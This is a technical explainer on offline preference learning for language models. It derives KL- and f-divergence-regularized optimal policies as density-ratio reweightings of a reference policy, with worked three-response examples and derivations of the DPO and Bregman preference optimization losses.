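# Estimating optimal policies as reweightings of a reference policy in offline preference learning

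## What does it mean to reweight a reference policy?

Offline preference learning tunes a language model on a fixed collection of human judgements about responses. The usual aim is a model whose responses people rate highly but which stays close to the starting model. Under the most common measure of closeness, the best such model multiplies the starting model's probability for each possible response by a weight that grows with the response's quality, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The starting model is already available, so only the weights are unknown. Statisticians call these weights density ratios and have several methods for estimating them from samples. Many preference learning methods are ways of estimating these ratios.

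### Policies, comparisons and rewards

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response, π(y|x), where x is the prompt and y is the response. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation, and researchers use the same word for language models. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) use the standard setup, in which the prompt is the situation and the complete response is a single action. The policy therefore makes one choice among a very large number of possible responses, with no sequence of actions to plan.

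The reference policy, π_ref, is the fixed model that training should stay near. It is usually a pre-trained model that has undergone supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline in which this model also generates two responses to each prompt, and a person picks the better one. Each record then holds a prompt, a preferred response and a dispreferred one. The reference policy need not be the model that generated the data, though. One dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used, with 170,000 dialogues, came from a large model whose identity they did not know, so they fine-tuned another model on the preferred responses alone and used it as the reference.

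Comparisons are popular because people find it hard to give consistent absolute scores, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) noticed in early experiments described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Choices are also noisy, since these researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts, compared with 25% for random guessing.

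Some datasets instead label each response as good or bad. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) describes a model of such data that treats the reference policy as a mixture, π_ref = α·p+ + (1−α)·p−, where p+ is the distribution of good responses, p− is the distribution of bad ones, and α is the share of good ones.

Because choices are noisy, most methods for comparisons start from a probabilistic model of choice. Suppose each response has a reward r(x,y), a number for its quality that nobody observes directly. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference between their rewards:

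P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) describes a person choosing between two responses as adding random noise to the reward of each and picking the one with the larger total. The distribution of the noise determines the link function, which converts a reward difference into the probability that the person prefers one response to the other. The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic link, which gives a probability of 50% when the rewards are equal, and 73% or 88% for the higher-reward response when they differ by 1 or 2. Most methods fix the link in advance, but Kallus leaves it unknown.

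Offline preference learning collects no new human judgements during training. The learner can still sample text from the policy or the reference policy and compute its probability, but if the policy moves toward responses unlike those in the dataset, nobody checks whether people like them. Ziegler and colleagues compared offline training with training that used fresh judgements throughout, using GPT-2, a small model by current standards. When the task was to continue a story in a cheerful or descriptive style, judges split almost evenly between the two resulting models. For summaries, a clear majority favoured the model trained with fresh judgements. Huang and colleagues also consider online feedback a remedy for overoptimization, in which true quality falls as training exploits errors in the estimated reward. They add that such feedback is costly and often impractical to gather, which is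 why offline methods remain of interest.

### The density ratio and the formula

The density ratio compares the two policies on a single response:

w(x,y) = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x).

A ratio of 3 means that the new policy produces the response three times as often as the reference does. The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the property that the average of any quantity under π equals the average under π_ref of that quantity multiplied by the ratio w. Weighted samples from the reference can therefore be used to estimate averages under a policy that nobody has trained yet. This works only if the reference gives some probability to everything the new policy can produce, because a probability of zero multiplied by any weight is still zero.

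The simplest weights are zero and one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) considers a dialogue system that must never curse. Reweighting multiplies the probability of every response with a curse word by zero and every other probability by one, then rescales the results to sum to one. The new policy never curses, and the remaining responses keep their original probabilities relative to one another.

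Rewards call for graded weights. The standard objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. The KL divergence is the average of log w under the new policy, and β, a positive number, sets the price of moving away. The policy that maximises this objective is

π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

a result with a short proof. Z(x) is the normaliser, the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses y. The density ratio of the best policy is thus exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x). Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule: the reference policy is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the tuned policy is the posterior.

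### Three responses, worked through

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the best response is the least likely.

| β | Response | Reference probability | exp(r/β) | Product | New probability | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.215 | 0.43 |
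| 1 | B | 0.4 | 2.718 | 1.087 | 0.467 | 1.17 |
| 1 | C | 0.1 | 7.389 | 0.739 | 0.318 | 3.18 |
| 0.5 | A | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.056 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | B | 0.4 | 7.389 | 2.956 | 0.332 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | C | 0.1 | 54.598 | 5.460 | 0.612 | 6.12 |

Z is the sum of the three products, which is 2.326 at β = 1 and 8.915 at β = 0.5. Dividing each product by Z gives the new probabilities.

At β = 1 the most likely response is B, even though C has a higher reward. The reference policy gives B four times the probability of C, and C's extra point of reward multiplies its weight relative to B by only 2.72. At β = 0.5 the same point multiplies it by 7.39, so C becomes the most likely response. The average reward rises from 0.6 under the reference to 1.10 at β = 1 and 1.56 at β = 0.5, while the KL divergence from the reference rises from 0 to 0.26 and 0.92.

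A policy that always answers C gets the full reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the reference is log(1/0.1), about 2.30. At β = 1 it therefore scores 2 − 2.30 = −0.30 on the objective, lower than both the reference policy (0.6) and the reweighted policy (0.84).

B gains probability at β = 1 but loses some at β = 0.5, even though its reward is the same. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β·log Z, which is 0.84 at β = 1 and 1.09 at β = 0.5. So a good response can lose probability when better ones exist and the penalty is weak.

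Adding 5 to every reward would not change the best policy, because Z would grow by the same factor as the weights. The best policy depends only on reward differences, as do people's choices under the Bradley–Terry model.

As β shrinks, the policy puts more probability on the highest-reward response. At β = 0.1, C already has more than 99.9% of the probability. Korbak and colleagues point out that with no penalty, the optimal policy puts all the probability on the highest-reward response, however well the reward captures what people like. They regard this as a flaw in the unpenalized objective, since a language model should produce a variety of texts.

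### Where the idea came from

The formula came to language models from robotics and control. In *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010) wanted a learner to improve on its past trials without losing the information in them, so they capped the KL divergence between the observed data and the new policy's behaviour. Their solution was the data distribution times an exponential weight, normalised. The results depended heavily on the initial policy. In simulated robot table tennis, a policy that began with about 24% successful hits could stall near 39%, while better initial policies led to as much as 59%. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) applied a KL penalty to sequence models to keep them close to their already trained versions. In *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019) reduced the reweighting to supervised learning. They fitted a new policy to logged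 actions, weighting each action in proportion to the exponential of its advantage, i.e. how much better it did than the average from the same situation. In the same year, Ziegler and colleagues tuned GPT-2 on human choices under a KL penalty and wrote down the reweighting formula for the optimal policy, though they trained by reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues then dropped both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits the policy's density ratios to paired comparisons by logistic regression. Explicit weights are still used. *PAWS*, by Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), applies the 2010 scheme to offline comparisons of robot movements, and *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a vision-language model on samples with weights exp(r/β)/Z.

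### What becomes easier, and what stays hard

Reweighting reduces the unknown to one function. The reference model already has the grammar, the facts and the range of plausible answers, so we only need to estimate a number for each response. In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) go a step further and show that the relative probabilities of responses are enough to identify the best policy, without a reward model or a normaliser. In the example at β = 1, dividing C's density ratio by A's cancels Z and gives 7.39, whose logarithm is 2, the difference between their rewards. DPO avoids computing Z by the same cancellation.

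Computing Z directly is infeasible for real text. Ziegler and colleagues generated story continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so each prompt had more than 10^112 possible continuations. Z can instead be estimated by sampling, because it is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy. In a test where they knew the reward function, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best attainable reward by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them, but larger KL divergences required too many samples to be practical.

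Estimating Z from samples can fail even with only three possible responses. If we draw ten responses from the reference policy, there is about a 35% chance that none of them is C. At β = 0.5, C contributes 5.46 of the 8.92 in Z, so a sample without C typically gives an estimate of only about 3.8, and the error can't be detected from the sample.

Even in larger samples, a few draws can carry much of the weight. Among 100 responses from the reference, about ten are C, and at β = 0.5 those ten carry 61% of the total weight. Huang and colleagues measure how well the reference covers a policy by the average density ratio under that policy, where lower values mean better coverage. The average is 1.65 at β = 1 and 4.03 at β = 0.5. Dividing the number of draws by this average gives the usual effective sample size, so the 100 draws are equivalent to about 61 equally weighted draws at β = 1 and 25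 at β = 0.5.

Longer responses make this problem worse because the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. A response of 500 tokens, each 1% more probable under the new policy, has a density ratio of about 145. Chen and colleagues show that if the ratios at each step are independent and identically distributed, the average squared weight grows exponentially with length. They describe the KL penalty as a deliberate way to keep the new policy's overlap with the reference large.

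In practice, people limit the weights manually or with a rule. Peng and colleagues found that some weights grew so large that the gradients exploded, so they capped the weights. Taranovic and colleagues adjust the penalty to reach a chosen effective sample size. If the penalty is too weak, training relies on a handful of examples, and if it is too strong, the weights become nearly uniform and the policy imitates good and bad examples almost equally.

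## Where does the reweighting formula come from, and how does the penalty shape it?

A few lines of algebra prove the reweighting formula for the KL penalty and show exactly how much lower the objective is under any other policy. With a different penalty, the weights still rise with the reward, but they may rise linearly instead of exponentially, and some may be zero.

### The best policy and the cost of missing it

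Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. A policy π scores

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

where the sum runs over all responses. Let π⋆ be the reweighted policy π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z. We don't yet know that it is the best policy, only that its probabilities are positive and sum to one. Taking logarithms of its definition and rearranging gives

r(y) = β·log(π⋆(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z.

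If we put this expression in place of the reward in J(π), the terms with π_ref cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π⋆).

Here KL(π‖π⋆) is the average of log(π/π⋆) under π. The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π⋆ is the unique best policy, with a score of β·log Z. Rafailov and colleagues prove the formula in essentially the same way.

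Every other policy π scores exactly β·KL(π‖π⋆) below π⋆ on the penalised objective. In the example with responses A, B and C at β = 1, π⋆ scores log 2.326 = 0.844. The reference policy scores 0.244 less and the policy that always answers C scores 1.147 less, and these gaps equal their divergences from π⋆. Because the objective subtracts a penalty from the reward, a policy can score far below π⋆ and still have a high reward, as the policy that always answers C does.

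The identity also applies when a model cannot represent π⋆. The best policy it can represent is then the one with the smallest KL(π‖π⋆). Suppose a model can never answer C. Its best option is to share C's probability between A and B in proportion to their probabilities under π⋆. This gives a KL(π‖π⋆) of log(1/0.682) = 0.382 and a score of 0.462, which is worse than the reference policy's 0.6.

### Other penalties

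An f-divergence measures distance with a convex function f of the density ratio w = π/π_ref:

D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) · f(w(y)), with f(1) = 0.

The KL divergence has f(u) = u·log u. The chi-squared divergence has f(u) = ½(u − 1)², so it is half the average squared distance of the ratio from 1. (Some papers leave out the ½, which only rescales β.)

The proof above depends on the logarithm, so the general case needs another tool. Belousov and Peters (2018), in *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement*, used Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for maximising under constraints, to derive the best policy in reinforcement learning. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, applied the same derivation to language models. The probabilities must sum to one, which brings in a multiplier λ, and none may be negative, which brings in a multiplier μ(y) ≥ 0 for each response.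 Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β·f′(w(y)) − λ + μ(y) = 0.

The multiplier μ(y) is zero for every response with positive probability. For all the responses that the policy uses, then, r − β·f′(w) equals the same number λ. The term β·f′(w) is the extra penalty for a little more probability on that response. If the reward minus this extra penalty were higher for one response than for another, moving some probability to the first would improve the score. When every μ(y) is zero, solving for the policy gives

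π⋆(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · (f′)⁻¹((r(x,y) − λ(x))/β),

where (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse function of f′ and λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Because f is convex, the solution is a global maximum. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, state the result in this form.

For KL, f′(u) = log u + 1 and λ is β·log Z − β. Subtracting a constant inside an exponential is the same as dividing by a constant outside it, so the KL formula can have 1/Z in front. This doesn't work for other penalties. Wang and colleagues first write the general solution with 1/Z in front, which is correct only for KL, though their main theorem doesn't rely on it. With a chi-squared penalty at β = 1, their formula would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.31, 0.50 and 0.19, and adding 5 to every reward would change them to 0.45, 0.42 and 0.12. The correct probabilities are 0.20, 0.56 and 0.24, whatever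 constant we add to the rewards. Wu and colleagues point out that a change in reward that depends only on the prompt never changes the best policy, because λ(x) changes by the same amount.

Finding λ(x) usually takes numerical methods, and for real text it is as impractical as computing Z. But λ(x), like Z, cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's. If both responses have positive probability, their reward difference is β·f′(w₁) − β·f′(w₂). Wang and colleagues use this to extend DPO to other penalties.

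The cost of missing the optimum also generalises. Substituting r = β·f′(w⋆) + λ into the objective shows that a policy with ratios w falls short of the best ratios w⋆ by

β · Σ π_ref(y) · [f(w) − f(w⋆) − f′(w⋆)·(w − w⋆)].

The bracket is the gap at w between the curve f and its tangent at w⋆. This kind of gap is called a Bregman divergence. For KL, the sum is KL(π‖π⋆) again. For chi-squared, the shortfall in the objective is β/2 times the squared error in the ratio, averaged under the reference policy, as long as all the best weights are positive.

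### A fixed budget instead of a fixed price

So far β has been the coefficient of the divergence penalty, chosen in advance. We can instead set a limit κ on the average divergence and look for the policy with the highest average reward within that limit. The 2010 robotics method worked this way. *GeMPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for diffusion models, writes out the Lagrangian for this constrained problem. The equation for each response is the same as before, except that β is now the multiplier on the constraint. It measures the rate at which the highest achievable average reward rises as κ increases.

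Kallus proves that the best policy under a budget has the general form above, with one β shared by all prompts and a separate λ(x) for each. The theorem requires the budget to be too small to allow a policy that always picks a highest-reward response. In the example, that policy has a KL divergence of 2.30, so it would be optimal under any larger budget. With a smaller budget, the best policy uses all of it.

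Each such budget corresponds to exactly one β, because the divergence of the best policy decreases continuously and strictly as β rises. In the example, a KL budget of 0.26 gives β = 1 and a budget of 0.92 gives β = 0.5. Kallus also derives the rate of this decrease, which for KL is the variance of the reward under the current policy divided by β³. Prompts therefore use more of the shared budget when their responses differ a lot in reward, and none when their responses are equally good.

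Changing the units of reward affects the two versions differently. If every reward doubles while β stays fixed, the policy moves further from the reference, just as if β had halved. If the budget is fixed instead, β doubles too and the policy stays the same, so the learner needs to know the rewards only up to a scale factor. This is useful when the link between rewards and choices is unknown.

### How fast the weights grow

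Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward for a prompt. Under the KL penalty, the logarithms of any two ratios differ by at most R/β. The ratios average 1 under the reference policy, so the smallest is at most 1 and the largest is at most exp(R/β). Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default. With rewards between 0 and 1, this permits ratios up to exp(10), about 22,000. A ratio also can't exceed 1/π_ref(y), but in practice this bound is loose because any particular long response has a tiny probability under the reference policy.

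Chi-squared weights grow linearly with reward. Since f′(u) = u − 1, the weight is 1 + (r − λ)/β, and if all the weights are positive, λ is the average reward under the reference. A response then gains probability if its reward is above that average, in proportion to the difference. In the example the average is 0.6, so at β = 1 the weights of A, B and C are 0.4, 1.4 and 2.4. The largest possible weight is 1 + R/β, which is 11 in the case where the largest possible KL weight is 22,000.

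The curvature of f explains the difference. If λ stays fixed, a small increase in a response's reward raises its ratio at a rate of 1/(β·f″(w)). For KL, f″(w) = 1/w, so the rate is w/β and the largest ratios rise fastest. For chi-squared, f″(w) = 1, so all positive ratios rise at the same rate, 1/β. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates penalties by whether f is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature stays above some positive constant. Chi-squared meets this condition, but KL doesn't, because its curvature falls towards zero as the ratio grows.

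Belousov and Peters place both penalties in a family with one parameter, which equals 1 for KL and 2 for chi-squared. If the starting policy gives every action the same probability, large positive values of the parameter remove the worst actions and share the probability equally among the rest. Large negative values put most of the probability on the best action and spread the remainder evenly over the others.

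Exchanging the two policies in the usual penalty, reverse KL or KL(π‖π_ref), gives forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), for which f(u) = −log u. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, show that its weights are β/(λ − r), with λ above the highest reward. Forward KL strongly discourages dropping responses that the reference gives, but does little to stop a rare response from becoming common. At β = 1, it gives C a probability of 0.448, compared with 0.318 under reverse KL. If C becomes ever rarer under the reference while A and B stay in the ratio 5 to 4, C's probability in the best policy goes to zero under reverse KL but approaches 0.28 under forward KL, so C's weight under forward KL has no upper limit. Zhao, Ji and colleagues also warn that forward KL stays finite even when a policy gives responses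 that the reference never gives. Offline data may then be unable to identify the best policy, unless we restrict the policy to responses that the reference can produce.

Experiments with trained models haven't shown that one penalty is clearly best. Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that DPO with the usual KL was more accurate on a dialogue dataset than DPO with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. When GPT-4 judged answers to a separate set of test questions, Jensen–Shannon did better than both the usual KL and forward KL.

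### When a weight reaches zero

The chi-squared weight is linear in reward, so it would become negative at low enough rewards. Probabilities can't be negative, so the weight is zero for any response whose reward is more than β below λ. Belousov and Peters calculate that all weights stay positive as long as β is larger than the gap between the reference's average reward and the lowest reward. In the example this gap is 0.6, so at β = 0.5 the new policy never gives A, which made up half of the reference's responses. With λ = 0.7, the weights of A, B and C are 0, 1.6 and 3.6, and their probabilities are 0, 0.64 and 0.36.

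This is a problem for any method that infers rewards from a policy. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β·f′(w) + λ, which correctly returns 1 for B and 2 for C. For A it returns 0.5 × (−1) + 0.7 = 0.2, but A's true reward is 0. Any reward for A up to 0.2 would have led to the same policy, so we can't recover A's reward from its ratio. The difference of 0.2 is the multiplier μ(A). Unlike λ, it applies only to A, so it doesn't cancel when we compare A with B.

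The KL penalty avoids this because its derivative, log u + 1, is undefined at zero and goes to negative infinity as u approaches zero. Giving a small enough probability to an excluded response therefore reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the expected reward, however bad the response. The optimal policy thus gives every response some probability, so every μ(y) is zero and we can recover all the rewards up to the shared constant λ. This is why Wang et al. and Wu et al. require f′ to be undefined at zero and the reference to give every response some probability. Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon also meet the condition on f′.

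*GeMPO* instead drops the requirement that probabilities be positive. At β = 0.5, the chi-squared formula then gives A a "probability" of −0.1. The formula holds for every response, but we can't sample directly from the result.

### Combining chi-squared with KL

Huang and colleagues add the chi-squared and KL penalties, which gives f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u·log u, with derivative u + log u. When the ratio u is large, the linear term dominates, so the weights grow roughly linearly, as under chi-squared alone. Near zero, the logarithm dominates and keeps every weight positive. Even a small KL term would be enough to do this.

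To find the weights, we solve w + log w = s, where s = (r − λ)/β. Taking exponentials of both sides gives w·exp(w) = exp(s). The Lambert W function, written W₀, is by definition the inverse of t·exp(t), so

w = W₀(exp((r − λ)/β)).

Huang and colleagues show that W₀(exp(s)) lies between s/2 and s when s is at least 1, and within a constant factor of exp(s) when s is below 1. They conclude that the ratio is at most of order 1 + R/β. The bound also holds without a hidden constant. The smallest ratio is at most 1, so w + log w is at most 1 there. At the largest ratio, w + log w is at most R/β higher, and log w is not negative, so w is at most 1 + R/β. By similar reasoning, no ratio falls below exp(−R/β), the same lower limit as under KL alone.

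The table gives the best policy under each penalty at β = 1.

| Penalty | f(u) | Weight | A | B | C | Ratio for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | – | 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| KL | u·log u | exp(r/β)/Z | 0.215 | 0.467 | 0.318 | 3.18 |
| Forward KL | −log u | β/(λ − r) | 0.225 | 0.327 | 0.448 | 4.48 |
| Chi-squared | ½(u − 1)² | 1 + (r − λ)/β, or 0 if negative | 0.200 | 0.560 | 0.240 | 2.40 |
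| Chi-squared plus KL | ½(u − 1)² + u·log u | W₀(exp((r − λ)/β)) | 0.351 | 0.472 | 0.177 | 1.77 |

The combined penalty keeps the policy closest to the reference, partly because it penalizes both divergences at once. Its average reward is 0.83, compared with 1.10 under KL. To compare the shapes more fairly, we can halve β for the combined penalty. The probabilities of A, B and C become 0.214, 0.524 and 0.262. A is then almost as rare as under KL at β = 1, but more of the probability it lost goes to B and less to C. The average reward is 1.05, slightly below KL's, and the largest ratio is 2.62 instead of 3.18.

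The combined penalty also makes the policy less sensitive to a high reward estimate. If C's reward rose from 2 to 3 at β = 1, its ratio would go from 3.18 to 5.59 under KL, but only from 1.77 to 2.35 under the combined penalty. This smaller increase would give up some reward if the extra point were real, but would do less damage if it were an error. The chi-squared term also directly penalizes moving to poorly covered responses, because the average density ratio, which Huang and colleagues use to measure coverage, equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence. KL gives much weaker control because it can stay small while the chi-squared divergence becomes very large. Huang and colleagues use the combined penalty as the basis of a training method for offline comparisons.

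### Every policy is optimal for some reward

The formula turns a reward into a policy, and we can also use it in the other direction. Take any policy π that gives positive probability to exactly the responses that the reference can give, and define

r_π(x,y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The implicit reward of a policy π is r_π = β log(π/π_ref). Multiplying the reference policy by exp(r_π/β) gives π back. Its probabilities already sum to one, so Z = 1, and π is the best policy for r_π under the KL penalty. For other penalties with f′ undefined at zero, the implicit reward is β·f′(π/π_ref), with λ = 0.

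Rafailov and colleagues prove that this way of writing rewards captures everything that can be learned from comparisons. Only reward differences between responses to the same prompt matter, so rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt are equivalent. In each set of equivalent rewards, exactly one has Z = 1 for every prompt, and it is the implicit reward of the best policy. For the KL policy at β = 1, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −0.84, 0.16 and 1.16, which are the true rewards minus log Z.

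An implicit reward depends on the penalty and the β that we assume. Suppose we take the optimal policy under the combined penalty at β = 1 and compute its implicit rewards as if the penalty were KL. The reward gap is then 0.52 between A and B and 0.41 between B and C, although both true gaps are 1. Replacing log u with u + log u gives the correct gaps. Doubling the assumed β doubles every gap.

Being optimal for its own implicit reward also doesn't show that a policy is good. A policy that answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each is optimal for a reward that ranks A first, C second and B last. The formula allows this reward, and only human comparisons can rule it out, by showing that people prefer C to B and B to A.

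## How do paired comparisons determine the ratio, and which losses estimate it?

People's choices between two responses to the same prompt show how likely one response should be relative to the other, so enough comparisons determine the whole reweighted policy. DPO is the best-known method for estimating these relative probabilities. Its loss is one of a family of losses that have the same ideal solution but weight individual comparisons differently during training.

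### What one pair reveals

The odds of one response against another are the probability of the first divided by the probability of the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that people prefer y₁ to y₂ are exp(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards. The same reward difference appears in the odds under the best policy, where Z(x) cancels:

π⋆(y₁|x) / π⋆(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

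The exponential is the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. This gives a formula without rewards, which Kim and colleagues use as their starting point:

π⋆(y₁|x) / π⋆(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · [P(y₁ preferred to y₂) / P(y₂ preferred to y₁)]^(1/β).

The reference model supplies the first factor, and human choices supply the second.

In the running example, B has one more point of reward than A, so people prefer it with probability σ(1) = 0.731. The preference odds are 0.731/0.269 = 2.718, and the reference policy's odds for B against A are 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. At β = 1, the optimal policy's odds are the product of these two, 2.175, which matches the ratio of the probabilities we found using Z, 0.467 and 0.215, up to rounding. At β = 0.5, the preference odds are squared before multiplying, and the product is 5.91.

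For C against A, the preference odds are 7.389 and the reference odds are 0.2, so the best policy gives C 7.389 × 0.2 = 1.478 times the probability of A. It gives B 2.175 times the probability of A. Counting A as 1, the three weights add up to 4.653, and dividing each by this total gives probabilities of 0.215 for A, 0.467 for B and 0.318 for C.

The Bradley–Terry model implies, without a direct comparison of B and C, that the odds for C against B are 7.389/2.718 = 2.718, so people should choose C 73% of the time. More generally, k responses need only k − 1 comparisons, if each is repeated often enough to give a reliable frequency. Further comparisons test the model. If people chose C over B only 60% of the time, no policy could match all three frequencies, and the fitted policy would be a compromise.

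The power 1/β also magnifies sampling errors. Suppose B wins 75% of a sample of choices instead of 73.1%. The preference odds are then 3 instead of 2.718, which is about 10% too high. At β = 1 the policy's odds are also about 10% too high, but at β = 0.1 they are 2.7 times their correct value.

### What comparisons leave open

If people compare only A and B, their choices determine the odds between these two but not the probability of C. A policy that gives C a probability of 0.9, B 0.0685 and A 0.0315 fits the comparisons exactly as well as the best policy. Its density ratio for B is only 0.17, even though people preferred B. A preferred response can therefore lose probability without increasing the loss, which partly explains why likelihoods often fall during training.

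We can picture each response to a prompt as a point, with a line between any two that people have compared. A chain of lines determines the odds between the responses at its ends, because we can multiply the odds along the chain. If no chain links two groups of responses, the comparisons determine the odds within each group but not how much probability each group should get. Repeating the same comparisons doesn't supply that missing information. A response that nobody has compared with another counts as a group of one.

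Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the data cover every pair and that every response has positive probability. Under these assumptions, matching all the odds recovers the best policy. Real datasets fall far short of this coverage. With one pair for each prompt, they give a single noisy comparison of two responses out of a vast number of possible ones. The learned odds for all other pairs depend on how the network generalises. Training usually starts from the reference policy, and because the network's parameters are shared across prompts and responses, training on one pair also changes the probability of similar text. The identification result doesn't show that these changes are the right ones.

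The compared pairs need not come from the reference policy, and some can appear much more often than others. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the solution is the same whichever pairs are compared, as long as chains of comparisons link all the responses. The choice of pairs affects where the model fits well if data is limited or the model is less flexible.

### From choices to the DPO loss

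The usual way to fit a reward model r to comparisons is maximum likelihood: choose the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. For a preferred response y_w and a dispreferred response y_l, the loss is −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), averaged over the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues replace each reward with the policy's implicit reward plus β·log Z(x), which cancels in the difference. What remains is the margin, the difference between the two implicit rewards:

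m = β·log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

The DPO loss is the average of −log σ(m). Computing it requires the log probability of each response under the policy and the reference, but no sampling. The same cancellation occurs under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of more than two responses.

DPO is a logistic regression. An ordinary logistic regression uses a weighted sum of input variables to predict the log odds of a yes-or-no outcome. DPO uses the margin to predict the log odds that a person prefers one response to the other. Fitting the regression therefore fits the logarithm of one response's density ratio divided by the other's. The regression has no intercept because swapping the two responses must reverse the sign of the prediction.

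The expected loss is smallest when the predicted preference probability equals the true one. Suppose people judge the same pair many times and prefer the first response with probability p. If m is the margin in favour of the first response, the expected loss is −p·log σ(m) − (1 − p)·log σ(−m). Its derivative with respect to m is σ(m) − p, so the minimum is at σ(m) = p. For B against A this gives m = 1, the true reward difference. The loss there is 0.582, compared with log 2 = 0.693 at the reference policy, where every margin is zero. No policy can reduce it further, because people don't always make the same choice between A and B.

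The gradient shows how training gets there. A step of gradient descent on one record moves the parameters in the direction

β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)].

The bracket raises the log probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Its weight, σ(−m), is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and small when the model ranks it correctly with confidence. At m = 1, the 73.1% of judgements that favour B each have a weight of 0.269, and the 26.9% that favour A each have a weight of 0.731. Multiplying each group's share by its weight gives 0.197 for both, so their contributions cancel and training on this pair stops.

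With a constant weight, the push towards B would never stop, because B always wins more often than A. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out the weight can make the model produce degenerate text.

### Estimating a ratio with a Bregman divergence

Logistic regression is only one way to estimate a ratio. The general problem starts with samples from two distributions, p and q, and asks for the ratio ρ = q/p at each point. *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) describes a framework, due to Sugiyama and colleagues, that covers several older methods. It measures the error of an estimate R at one point with a convex function h:

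h(ρ) − h(R) − h′(R)·(ρ − R).

This is again a Bregman divergence, now with the tangent at R. If h is strictly convex, the divergence is positive unless R = ρ. With h(R) = R², it equals the squared error (ρ − R)².

The true ratio is unknown, so we can't calculate this error for a single sample. We can still minimise its average under p. The term h(ρ) doesn't depend on the estimate, so we can drop it. The only other term with the true ratio is −h′(R)·ρ, and averaging something times q/p under p is the same as averaging it under q. The loss is then

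average under p of [h′(R)·R − h(R)] − average under q of h′(R),

which we can compute from the two sets of samples. This works because the tangent is at the estimate R, so the unknown ratio enters only linearly, apart from the term we dropped. If the tangent were at the true ratio, as it was in the formula for the cost of missing the best policy, the loss would contain h′(ρ), and we could not remove it in this way.

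*One-step Diffusion Models with Bregman Density Ratio Matching* (2025) uses the same approach outside language models, for image generation, and lists the squared loss and a KL loss among the possible choices.

### Bregman preference optimization

Kim and colleagues apply this framework to comparisons in a method they call Bregman preference optimization (BPO). For each record they define a data ratio and a model ratio:

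R_data = P(y_l preferred to y_w) / P(y_w preferred to y_l),

R = [π(y_l|x)·π_ref(y_w|x) / (π(y_w|x)·π_ref(y_l|x))]^β = exp(−m).

The data ratio is the odds against the observed choice. It is 0.368 for a record in which B beat A and 2.718 for a record in which A beat B. The model ratio R is the current policy's prediction of those odds. If training starts at the reference policy, R is initially 1 for every record. A small R means the model confidently agrees with the label, and a large R means it confidently disagrees.

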